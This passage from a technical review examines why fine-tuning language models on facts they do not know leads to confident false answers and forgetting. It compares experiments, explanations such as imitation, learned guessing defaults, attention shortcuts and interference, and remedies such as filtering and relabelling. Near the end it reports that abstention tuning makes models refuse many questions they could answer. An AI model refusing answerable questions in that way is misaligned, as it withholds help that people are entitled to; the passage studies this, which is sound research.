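Gekhman and colleagues spread their Unknown examples evenly over all 12 kinds of question. In real datasets, the unknown facts may be concentrated in one area, such as a company's products or events after the model's pretraining. Dang, Hu and colleagues tested this case in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught 2,000 of the biographies to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, through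 further pretraining, and kept half of those 2,000 for testing. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

The baseline model trained for three epochs on questions about known people. In each variant, Dang and colleagues replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people and left the other three attributes unchanged. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half, from 55% to 25% for birth years and from 44% to 18% for universities. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by at most about three points. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata, which were not in the training data, fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%.

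Dang and colleagues found that the share of unknown facts within an attribute mattered less than whether any known ones remained. When they replaced a growing share of the known examples with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply as unknown examples came to dominate. When they removed the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown ones caused severe damage. A dataset in which only 2% of the examples are unknown could therefore do serious harm if that 2% includes every question about, say, drug dosages.

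Part of this loss may come from missing practice, though, because a model that trains on no known birth years gets no practice at recalling birth years, whether or not the data includes unknown ones. Comparing it with a model trained on no birth-year questions would separate this effect from that of the unknown facts, much as the deletion test did for PaLM 2-S.

These losses appeared after a single epoch. Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 52% of its baseline value after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after twenty. Larger models did no better, with drops of 81% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B after one epoch, though their learning rate was lower than the small model's. Training for only a few epochs is therefore not the same as early stopping, which chooses a version of the model by testing it. The test facts came from invented biographies the model had only recently learned,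 which it may lose more easily than facts from ordinary pretraining. In a repeat with real facts, the drop was smaller but still large, at 37%.

Dang and colleagues also put unknown facts into reasoning tasks. In one task, the model had to give the year of the tenth anniversary of a person's death, and the target answer stated the year of death before adding ten. After training on this task with people it did not know, the model's accuracy on the same task for people it did know fell from 68% to 9%. Its accuracy on the other 11 reasoning tasks hardly changed. A chain of thought can therefore contain a harmful unknown fact even when the reasoning is easy.

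The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues rewrote each reasoning question in several ways and measured the drop in performance on the new versions. The drop was about two-thirds as large as on the original task when the wording stayed similar but the meaning changed, and about a quarter as large when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same.

A small study of biology terms suggests that training a model on facts it already knows helps it retain them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tests whether a model can match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, to their identifier codes. The model knew 43 of the pairs before tuning, and it forgot those missing from the training data faster and more often than those included. With only 43 pairs, this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees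 with the protective effect of known examples in the other studies.

### Learning new facts with less damage

Learning new facts does not have to cause this harm. *MixSD* (2026) reports a method that brings the training targets closer to what the model would write on its own. In its tests, models trained this way learned the new material almost perfectly and kept up to 100% of the base model's performance on other tasks, while standard tuning kept as little as 1%. This is evidence that much of the damage comes from how the model learns the facts. It does not show that unknown facts are safe to include in an ordinary dataset, because the large losses came from standard tuning.

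A model can also keep its old abilities because it fails to learn the new facts. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of teaching three models facts from the LiveNews dataset, almost none of which they knew beforehand. The method that best preserved general abilities relied on the model's own attempts at an answer, which were mostly wrong, and it left the models with less than 11% accuracy on the new facts. A finding that new facts did little harm therefore shows little unless the model also learned them. The same caution applies to the neutral result with early stopping on PaLM 2-S.

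### From short questions to long answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with answers of a few words. People rarely build instruction datasets from such questions or train for 50 epochs; Dang and colleagues treat one to five as typical. Instructions usually ask for an explanation or a biography, and the answer mixes claims the model knows with claims it doesn't.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study with Llama-2 7B. They had the base model write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with the help of retrieved documents. They tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on 183 other people. They scored the answers with FActScore, the percentage of separate factual claims in an answer that a reference source supports. The same model wrote both training sets, so the sets should differ mostly in their facts and less in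 their style.

| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
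| Preference training towards biographies written with documents | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Tuning on more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model. The biographies written with documents scored 55.4, but the model tuned on them scored 35.7, while the model tuned on biographies written from memory scored 37.9. Both models made about the same number of correct claims, but the one tuned on the more accurate data made about two more false claims per biography. The 2.2-point gap is small for a test on 183 people and could partly be chance.

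The effect is much larger in preference training. Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. When the preferred biographies came from the model with access to documents and the rejected ones from the model's own memory, FActScore fell to 23.5. The trained model made more claims per biography than either of the models that had written its training data, and nearly three-quarters of its claims were false. New facts may not be the only cause, because this setup also pushes the model away from what it would normally write. When both biographies in a pair came from memory and the one with the better FActScore was preferred, the score rose to 41.6.

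Lin and colleagues inferred that the retrieved documents had supplied facts the model did not know, but they did not check which claims in the training biographies were unknown to it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked this for each claim in a general instruction dataset. They took human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and used another model to split them into claims and write five questions about each one. A claim counted as known if the base model, Qwen3-4B, answered at least two of the questions correctly and contradicted the claim on no more than two.

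They then built three versions of the dataset, in which the factual claims in the answers were all known, half known or all unknown to the model. Each version had the same instructions, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. After tuning, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

| Share of known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
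| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The difference in refusals is the most direct evidence here that unknown facts encourage confabulation. Unlike the PaLM 2-S experiment, this one gave the models a way to decline. All three saw the same number of refusals in training, but the one trained only on known claims refused for 43% of the people it was asked to write about, while the one trained only on unknown claims refused for less than 1%.

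The model trained on known claims also made 37% fewer supported claims than the half-known version. Its unsupported claims fell much further, from about 6,500 to about 2,500, as estimated from the percentages in the table. Some of its better accuracy probably comes from declining to write about the most obscure people. Becker and colleagues also report FActScores of 69.9 and 38.7 for these two models, but their version of the measure counts every refusal as fully supported, so the scores exaggerate the difference in biography quality.

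Going from half known to all unknown made almost no further difference to the share of supported claims. A second test with a wider range of subjects showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, with shares of 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%. The linear fit for PaLM 2-S may therefore not apply to long answers, where a moderate share of unknown claims could cause most of the harm. The shape of the relationship is still uncertain, because Becker and colleagues tested only three proportions on one small model, and the answers with more known claims were also longer.

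## Why training on unknown facts produces false answers

Training on unknown facts can make a model give false answers, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If tuning teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, developers can change the examples to teach a different response, such as "I don't know." If learning new facts instead damages the model's memory of old ones, those examples will not restore the old facts.

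Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The model may imitate people who know more than it does, learn a default response to unfamiliar questions, learn to ignore the names in a question, or overwrite old facts with similar new ones. More than one can be true, and the experiments behind them often measure different failures.

### Imitating someone who knows more

In a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarised, OpenAI's John Schulman argued that instruction tuning can teach a model to make things up even when every target answer is true. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in more detail. It has six steps:

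1. The person who writes a target answer knows things the base model doesn't, and writes with the confidence of someone who knows.
2. Training rewards the model for producing that answer, whatever the model itself knows.
3. If the model knows the fact, it can produce the answer by recalling it. Schulman's example is a question about the genre of *Star Wars*. The model learns nothing new about the film, but it learns to recall answers and state them.
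4. If the model doesn't know the fact, it can reduce the loss by memorising this one answer or by learning to give plausible answers to questions of this kind. Schulman's example is the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, for a model whose pretraining data did not include it.
5. Memorising one answer doesn't help with other questions, and the purpose of tuning is to teach behaviour that generalises. If the behaviour does generalise, the model has learned to guess.
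6. The writer can't see what the model knows, so the writer can't leave these examples out.

A small invented example shows what perfect imitation would look like. Suppose writers produce short notes on Swedish potters and always state the birthplace, which they know. For a potter called Anna Lind, the model's beliefs are 40% Stockholm, 30% Gothenburg, 20% Malmö and 10% Uppsala. Write *h* for the fact that the writer knows and the model doesn't. The model's best prediction of the writer's answer *y* to the instruction *x* is then

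$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

A writer who knows that Lind came from Gothenburg always writes "Gothenburg", so each city gets the probability the model already gave it. "I don't know" gets zero because no writer wrote it. Sampling from this distribution means picking a city at random, weighted by these probabilities, and stating it as if it were known. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the sampled city is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. Always choosing the most probable city raises this to 40%, but the model still states the answer without any doubt.

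Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't solve the problem if they reflect what the writers don't know. Suppose the writers know 95 of 100 answers and write "I don't know" for the other five, while the model knows only 60. Even if the model doesn't know those five either, a model that imitates the writers perfectly will decline five questions and guess at the other 35 it doesn't know.

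A wrong guess can also lead to further errors. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this formally for models that imitate experts. An expert who writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" has probably read the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about what the restaurant serves. If a model generates the same sentence by chance, it is no evidence about the menu, but the model continues as though it were. In the potter example, once the model has written "Gothenburg", the probability it assigns to Gothenburg rises from 30% to 100%, because an expert would have written it only if they knew. The model may then describe her childhood by the harbour.

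The argument also applies to missing skills. The question "What is 37 × 24?" contains all the information needed to answer it, but a writer who is good at mental arithmetic may write only 888. A model that needs to work through the steps, if trained on that answer, will learn to write a plausible three-digit number. If using a calculator carries a small penalty, a model that imitates this writer will use it only as often as the writer does, which is too rarely if the model is worse at arithmetic.

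Builders could in principle fix this by putting everything the writer knows into the prompt, but people rely on a lot of knowledge without noticing, and the model gives no warning when some of it is missing.

One objection from readers who commented on Goldberg's post was that tuning all of a model's parameters can teach it the new fact, much as pretraining does, and pretraining doesn't seem to teach models to lie. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with synthetic biographies weaken this objection, because their model began making overconfident predictions about unseen people during pretraining. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so its output probabilities contained some information about whether it was guessing.

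The other objection was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found less hallucination in supervised models than in either base models or models trained further with reinforcement learning. But that paper counted made-up information in tasks such as summarising, where the model is given the source text. Goldberg explicitly restricts the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, so the InstructGPT result doesn't test it.

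The imitation argument is right about what the loss rewards, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, which guess a tuned model will make on a new question, or whether the model can detect that it is guessing.

### A learned default for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose an answer to both questions. They suggest that a model learns a common response to the unfamiliar examples in its training data, then falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar. They call this response a "blind guess". As a formula, it is

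$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i \in U} L(Q, s_i)$$

Here *U* is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*, *Q* is a distribution of answers that is the same for every question, and *L* is the loss. The formula gives the *Q* with the lowest loss across the unfamiliar examples. In instruction tuning, each answer's probability in this *Q* is its frequency among those examples.

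Suppose the correct answer is B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. A model that assigns equal probability to A, B, C and D has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, per question. It can halve that loss to log 2, or about 0.69, by assigning equal probability to only B and C, without learning any of the facts.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model, after seeing a few solved examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. They then built two training sets, each with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were split equally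 between B and C.

Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D. Only the unfamiliar training examples had a skewed answer distribution, so the second model must have learned to associate that skew with unfamiliar questions.

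A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

| Target answers in training | Answers to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
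| The same number of "I don't know" answers, regardless of familiarity | A mixture of answers and "I don't know", at about the same rates as for familiar questions |

The last model, the control, was trained on as many admissions of ignorance as the second but didn't learn when to use them. We would expect the same result from a model that imitates a writer whose gaps in knowledge differ from its own. The second model's success shows that a base model has some usable signal of what it doesn't know, which tuning can connect to a suitable response.

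Rewards can change the default too. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. If the model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, its expected score for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

When abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, any chance of being right made guessing the better choice. A random guess among four options had an expected score of −1.75, and the models guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the models abstained more on unfamiliar questions. Both versions started from a model that had already been trained, with supervision,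 to abstain on 50% of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA ones.

The same pattern appeared in reward models, which score answers for use in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models on unfamiliar examples that were all correct, and others on unfamiliar examples that were all incorrect. On new unfamiliar answers, the models trained on correct examples tended to predict high scores, while those trained on incorrect examples tended to predict low ones.

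This matters for long answers, where checking every claim during training takes a lot of work. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, which was also the reward model's base model. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects contained mostly false claims, so the reward model trained on them learned to give low scores to answers on such subjects, while the one trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overestimated them.

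| Training method | True claims in biographies | True claims in book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

When describing the premise of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the instruction-tuned model invented a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model from the bottom row of the table wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, and only the "short films" part was wrong. This model defaulted to giving less detail about unfamiliar subjects.

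Kang and colleagues' explanation works best for questions a model knows nothing about, and they acknowledge that many real questions are only partly familiar. Their experiments also covered a narrow range of tasks. They trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This may have made individual facts harder to memorise and blind guessing more likely, because a model that has memorised every unknown fact can reduce its training loss without guessing.

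Defaults can also affect questions that a model previously answered correctly. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) describes this effect in an earlier experiment on T5, a Google model, and calls it "Frequency Shock". Before tuning, T5 correctly completed a sentence about Marat Makhmutov's birthplace with "Moscow". After training on data in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer to five birthplace questions, it said "Baku". Kazemi and colleagues explain that Baku was more common in the tuning data than the model would have predicted from pretraining, so the model began to predict it too often.

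The effect was large enough to cancel the benefits of tuning. Tuning raised T5's accuracy from 35.2% to 51.9% when the answers had similar frequencies in the training and test sets, but lowered it from 19.5% to 18.0% when the two sets had no answers in common. On that second test, the untuned model reached 27.0% accuracy when shown a few solved examples.

### Shortcuts that ignore the subject

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that a model can have a fact stored and still give a generic answer because tuning on obscure facts teaches it to rely on the form of the question and pay less attention to the name in it. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, the model can do quite well by answering "actor" without recalling anything about the person.

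The first experiment was a simulation with controlled pretraining data. Each fact had a subject token, a relation token and an answer token. Some subjects appeared often in pretraining and others rarely, but every fact appeared at least once. Tuning then replaced the relation token with a new one that stood for a question, so the model had to learn to answer in a new format.

Tuning on the most popular facts gave accuracy about 10 points higher than tuning on the least popular ones. The gap appeared even when the model could produce every fact correctly in the original format, so missing knowledge can't explain it. The gap depended on how strongly the model had stored the facts, narrowing with more pretraining and growing when the simulation made rare subjects even rarer.

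Ghosal and colleagues call this strength *fact salience*. They define it for a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a single layer. For a subject *s*, relation *r* and answer *a*,

$$S(s, r, a) = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s)$$

Here φ(*s*) and φ(*a*) are the vectors that represent the subject and answer tokens, and *W*_V is a learned matrix that stores associations between tokens. The salience is the score that the correct answer gets from the subject alone.

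The model's output also depends on *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token in the question contributes. Suppose the question is "What is this person's occupation?" and the person is a botanist. Let the name contribute a score of *S* to "botanist", and let the form of the question contribute a score of 1 to "actor". If the name receives a share α of the attention, the model answers correctly when

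$$\alpha S > 1 - \alpha$$

Take a famous botanist with *S* = 8 and an obscure one with *S* = 2. At α = 0.5, the model gets both occupations right. If tuning lowers α to 0.2, "botanist" scores only 0.4 for the obscure botanist, below the 0.8 for "actor", so the model gets that occupation wrong. It still gets the famous botanist right, because "botanist" scores 1.6 against 0.8. Both facts are still stored in *W*_V, but the *attention imbalance* prevents the model from recalling the weaker one.

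Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in the one-layer model, training moves attention towards whichever token better predicts the target answer. This is usually the subject's name when the fact is well known, but it may be the question token when the fact is poorly stored. Because questions about the same relation share a question token, each update changes the attention for every subject in that relation. Training on obscure actors can therefore keep the model from using facts it has stored about botanists, while training on famous people helps to counteract this.

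The prediction held in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Ghosal and colleagues split three question sets into better-known and lesser-known halves, using the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page for two sets and the base model's loss for the third. Tuning on the better-known half beat tuning on the lesser-known half by 7 points on history questions from MMLU, 6 points on PopQA and 4 points on EntityQuestions. The better-known half also generally matched or beat the whole dataset. A random half did only slightly worse than the better-known half, which fits the theory that familiar facts offset the effect of obscure ones.

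Popular people might also have different occupations from obscure ones, so the halves could differ in more than salience. To rule this out, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets with only three kinds of question. The answer was always the USA for countries, soccer for sports and actor for occupations. One set used well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other used obscure ones. The test questions all had other answers.

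| Llama-7B | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20.1% |
| Tuned on obscure subjects | 37.4% |
| Tuned on well-known subjects | 44.5% |

The target answers were identical, so answer frequencies can't explain the 7-point gap. The gap was largest on less popular test facts and almost absent on the most popular fifth. The model tuned on well-known subjects also attended more to the subject's name. Dang and colleagues later found that models' attention to the key names in a question similarly fell when they were taught new knowledge, and that errors were more common where it fell further.

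Shortcuts could also explain why known examples of the same kind protect a model, as Dang and colleagues found for birth years and universities. They explain less well why PaLM 2-S got worse at kinds of question that were absent from its tuning data. In the one-layer theory, the damage spreads through a question token that other relations don't share, so it wouldn't reach them. Questions put to a real model have many words in common, though, so the damage might spread further.

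For PaLM 2-S, facts that the base model recalled only with some prompts made better training data than facts it always recalled. Ghosal and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because their better-known half of the questions was a broad category and probably included many such partly known facts. Both results show that poorly stored facts are a bad choice.

### Interference between similar names

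In the shortcut theory, facts survive in the model but no longer reach its answers. Kaplan and colleagues propose that learning a new fact can also disturb stored associations, especially for subjects that the model represents in similar ways. They tested this against two alternatives. If tuning only taught the model to answer without grounds, the names in the new facts shouldn't matter. If the model were running out of room, damage should depend mainly on how many facts it had to store.

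Researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that invented places were in real countries, which were chosen at random. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise the same. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1 million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

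At 1 million facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy by 39 points from its peak on real places that the model had known well. The random identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every size. Both sets added the same number of facts, so this is strong evidence against the model simply running out of room for them. City-like names caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting and random identifiers about 4, whether the answers were real countries, invented country names or random labels.

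Kaplan and colleagues then made the names less city-like by replacing one or two of their tokens with tokens from random identifiers. Before tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting |
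|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose steadily with similarity, which is better evidence for interference than comparing only the two extremes would be. The model's internal representations of known places also shifted by about 11% after training on city-like names, compared with 5% after training on random identifiers.

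To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as an associative memory, in which every subject has a vector called a *key* and every answer has a vector of its own. The memory is the sum of all the links between keys and answers. To answer a question, the model applies this memory to the subject's key and picks the answer with the highest score. If two keys are similar, a link written for one also affects the other.

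When training adds a new fact, the score of any answer *y* for an old subject changes by approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{score}_y(\text{old}) = \eta \times A_y \times \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *A*_y is how strongly training on the new fact pushes the model towards answer *y*, and the last term is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece involves an equally large *A*_y, but affects the answer for Milan less because the keys overlap less.

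One such push is unlikely to change the answer. Milan's score for Italy starts some distance ahead of its score for any other country, and the model forgets the fact only when a competitor closes that gap. Call the gap *m*. For *M* new facts, the probability of forgetting is roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = M \times \text{average squared overlap}$$

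where *d* is the number of dimensions in each key and *g* is a function that falls as its input rises. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or larger training steps, and less likely if the model was more confident to begin with. Teaching 100 times as many facts makes the typical disturbance 10 times as large.

When they trained the same model on real known and unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 13 points on HighlyKnown facts and about 21 points on MaybeKnown ones. This result also fits the role of confidence.

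Putting the measured similarities directly into the formula ranks these two conditions in the wrong order. With an overlap of 0.45, a million random identifiers give *S* a value of about 200,000. With an overlap of 0.71, 10,000 city-like names give only about 5,000. The random identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. The overlap that matters must be much smaller for random identifiers than the measured value, perhaps because all names share features that aren't used in recalling a country. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, not as a way to calculate how much. Its derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during tuning and that no two new facts share an answer, and neither was true in their experiments.

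Another of their tests helps separate interference from shortcuts. When they updated only the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, accuracy on known facts still fell to 78.2%, compared with 78.0% when they updated everything. When they updated only the attention parameters, accuracy stayed at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Forgetting can therefore happen without any change to the attention parameters. This doesn't rule out shortcuts in other datasets, because half of the training examples here were well-known facts, which Ghosal and colleagues would expect to prevent attention imbalance.

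### Forgetting and guessing need separate tests

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that their results point to interference and are hard to explain by a purely behavioural cause. The evidence supports this conclusion for factual forgetting, because how much the model forgot depended on the new names, even though the facts it was learning were equally unfamiliar in each case.

Their experiment provides much less evidence about confabulation, because it tested only facts the model already knew. A model trained on random identifiers could still remember that Milan is in Italy but have become more willing to guess about towns it had never learned about. Even a test with unfamiliar towns could miss this change, since the model might learn to guess only about names that look like computer code.

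In Goldberg's version of the imitation argument, training on known facts encourages recall, and false answers come from training on examples the model can't answer. The argument therefore doesn't predict that a model will forget Milan. The behavioural explanation that Kaplan and colleagues tested makes the stronger claim that a habit of guessing spreads to facts the model knows well. Their evidence against that claim does little to weaken Goldberg's argument.

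Kang and colleagues provide better evidence on guessing, because they compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar questions and gave some models a way to decline. The biography experiment by Becker and colleagues supports their findings for longer answers. Training on unknown claims almost eliminated refusals, which interference with well-known facts can't easily explain.

Two further results from Becker and colleagues are consistent with a learned default. Training only on known claims also made models refuse some questions they could have answered, as expected if models recognize familiar facts imperfectly. Training on the model's own answers, following the FLAME method of Lin and colleagues, gave no better factual accuracy than standard tuning. Those answers can contain confident guesses, so training on them can still teach the model to guess, even though the text is close to what it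 would normally write.

Many other results fit more than one explanation. Interference could explain the losses in Dang and colleagues' experiments, because the invented people probably had names similar to those of people the model had already learned about, but the lower attention to names could also explain them. Ghosal and colleagues' test accuracy can't be used to tell whether a fact is hidden or damaged either, although their simulation shows that an imbalance in attention is enough to hide a fact.

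A more decisive experiment would train some models on city-like names and others on the same number of random identifiers, then ask them all about real places that the base model either knew well or had never learned. Every model would also have practised answering "I don't know". If interference is the cause, city-like names should do more damage to answers about the places the base model knew well. If imitation produces a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should make models less likely to admit ignorance about the places it had never learned.

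## Handling examples that go beyond the model's knowledge

Suppose a developer tests the base model and finds that it can't answer a third of the questions in a tuning set. The developer can drop those examples, change their answers to "I don't know", rewrite the answers to contain only what the model knows, or keep the examples and change the training method. These options take very different amounts of effort, and they don't all address the same failure.

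### Dropping or postponing examples

Examples that go beyond the model's knowledge are easy to drop when they are short questions. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, deleting the Unknown examples barely hurt performance with early stopping and prevented most of the damage from long training. Ordinary instruction data is harder to filter, because a target answer may run to several paragraphs and no answer sampled from the model will match it exactly.

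Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, propose a filter for such data called NOVA. It has five steps:

1. Show the base model a few solved examples and sample several answers to the instruction.
2. Measure how much the answers vary, using the model's internal state at the last token of each one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these states, the score is *F*_ins = ½ log det Σ plus a constant. It is low when the answers are similar.
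3. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Find the group that best matches the target answer, and divide its size by the number of samples to get *F*_res.
4. Compute familiarity as *F*_res / *F*_ins.
5. Rank the examples by familiarity and, separately, by a quality score from a reward model trained on 3,751 expert-labelled examples. Average the two ranks and keep the best examples.

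If six of ten sampled answers explain the difference between HTML and CSS in the same way as the target, *F*_res is 0.6. Anyone implementing step 4 should check that *F*_ins is positive, because if it is negative, a better match to the target would lower the familiarity score.

Si and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B on subsets of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the Alpaca dataset with answers written by GPT-4. They used FActScore to measure the accuracy of biographies and MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, to measure instruction following.

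| Training data | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but badly damaged instruction following. Adding the quality score recovered nearly all of the loss and kept more than half of the gain in accuracy. Some of NOVA's advantage over training on the whole dataset may come from using less data, since three other selection methods that ignore familiarity also reached 46.7 to 47.2 with 5% of the examples. NOVA's score fell to 46.9 when it kept 15%.

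The most computationally demanding step is sampling several full answers to every instruction, although the builder has to do this only once. The method also doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. Every model in the comparison, including NOVA's, responded to every request for a biography.

Dropping too many examples can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model only on facts it knew perfectly, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which it had produced only occasionally, fell from about 16% to 5%. Training on a mixture that included unknown facts left it at about 14%.

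A builder can also postpone the harder examples. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted about 169,000 question-answer pairs with SliCK and first tuned Qwen2-7B only on the MaybeKnown ones. When test accuracy stopped rising, they sorted all the pairs again and trained on every pair that was now MaybeKnown, including some that had started as Unknown. Each epoch of this second round also included a fresh 20% sample of the HighlyKnown pairs to limit forgetting.

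Accuracy rose from 29.9% before tuning to 33.0% after the first round and 33.8% after the second. For LLaMA3-8B, the second round added only 0.4 points. Further rounds didn't help. Li, Fu and colleagues report that their method increased the knowledge acquired by 24%, which means the second round added 24% as many new HighlyKnown pairs as the first. The total number of HighlyKnown pairs rose by 7.5%.

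Much of the apparent progress on hard examples may be measurement noise. After the first round, 7.0% of the pairs that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown were MaybeKnown. But when Li, Fu and colleagues tested the untuned model twice, 5.1% of such pairs also changed to MaybeKnown. Without the HighlyKnown sample, accuracy was 33.62% whether or not the second round included the formerly Unknown pairs. The method is a reasonable way to get slightly more from partly known facts, but there is little evidence that it makes unknown ones usable.

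### Relabelling with "I don't know"

Relabelling gives the model examples of what to do when it lacks an answer, which filtering does not. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, R-Tuning. The builder asks the model every question in the training set, keeps the reference answers to the questions it gets right, and replaces the rest with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA showed that a model can extend the "I don't know" response to new unfamiliar questions.

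Training a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer also makes it abstain on some questions it could have answered. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) relabelled a set of short factual questions to teach a model to abstain. The tuned model abstained on 85% of the test questions it didn't know, but also on 36% of those it did know, and it answered only 53% of the known ones correctly.

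*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a similar drawback for models that can use retrieved documents as well as their own memory. Tuning two models with Trust-Align raised their rates of correct abstention from 36% and 57% to about 90%, but they then attempted only 43–44% of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such tuning, abstained correctly 88% of the time and attempted 79% of answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* concludes that tuning for abstention moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining, rather than improving it.

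An and colleagues blame much of the excessive refusal on bad labels. A model that guesses correctly gets a "known" label, while one that knows the fact but formats its answer badly gets "unknown". Training then demands opposite behaviour on questions that look almost the same to the model. To remove these cases, they train a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. If **x** is the internal state and the classifier has weights **w** and offset *b*, the distance from its decision boundary is

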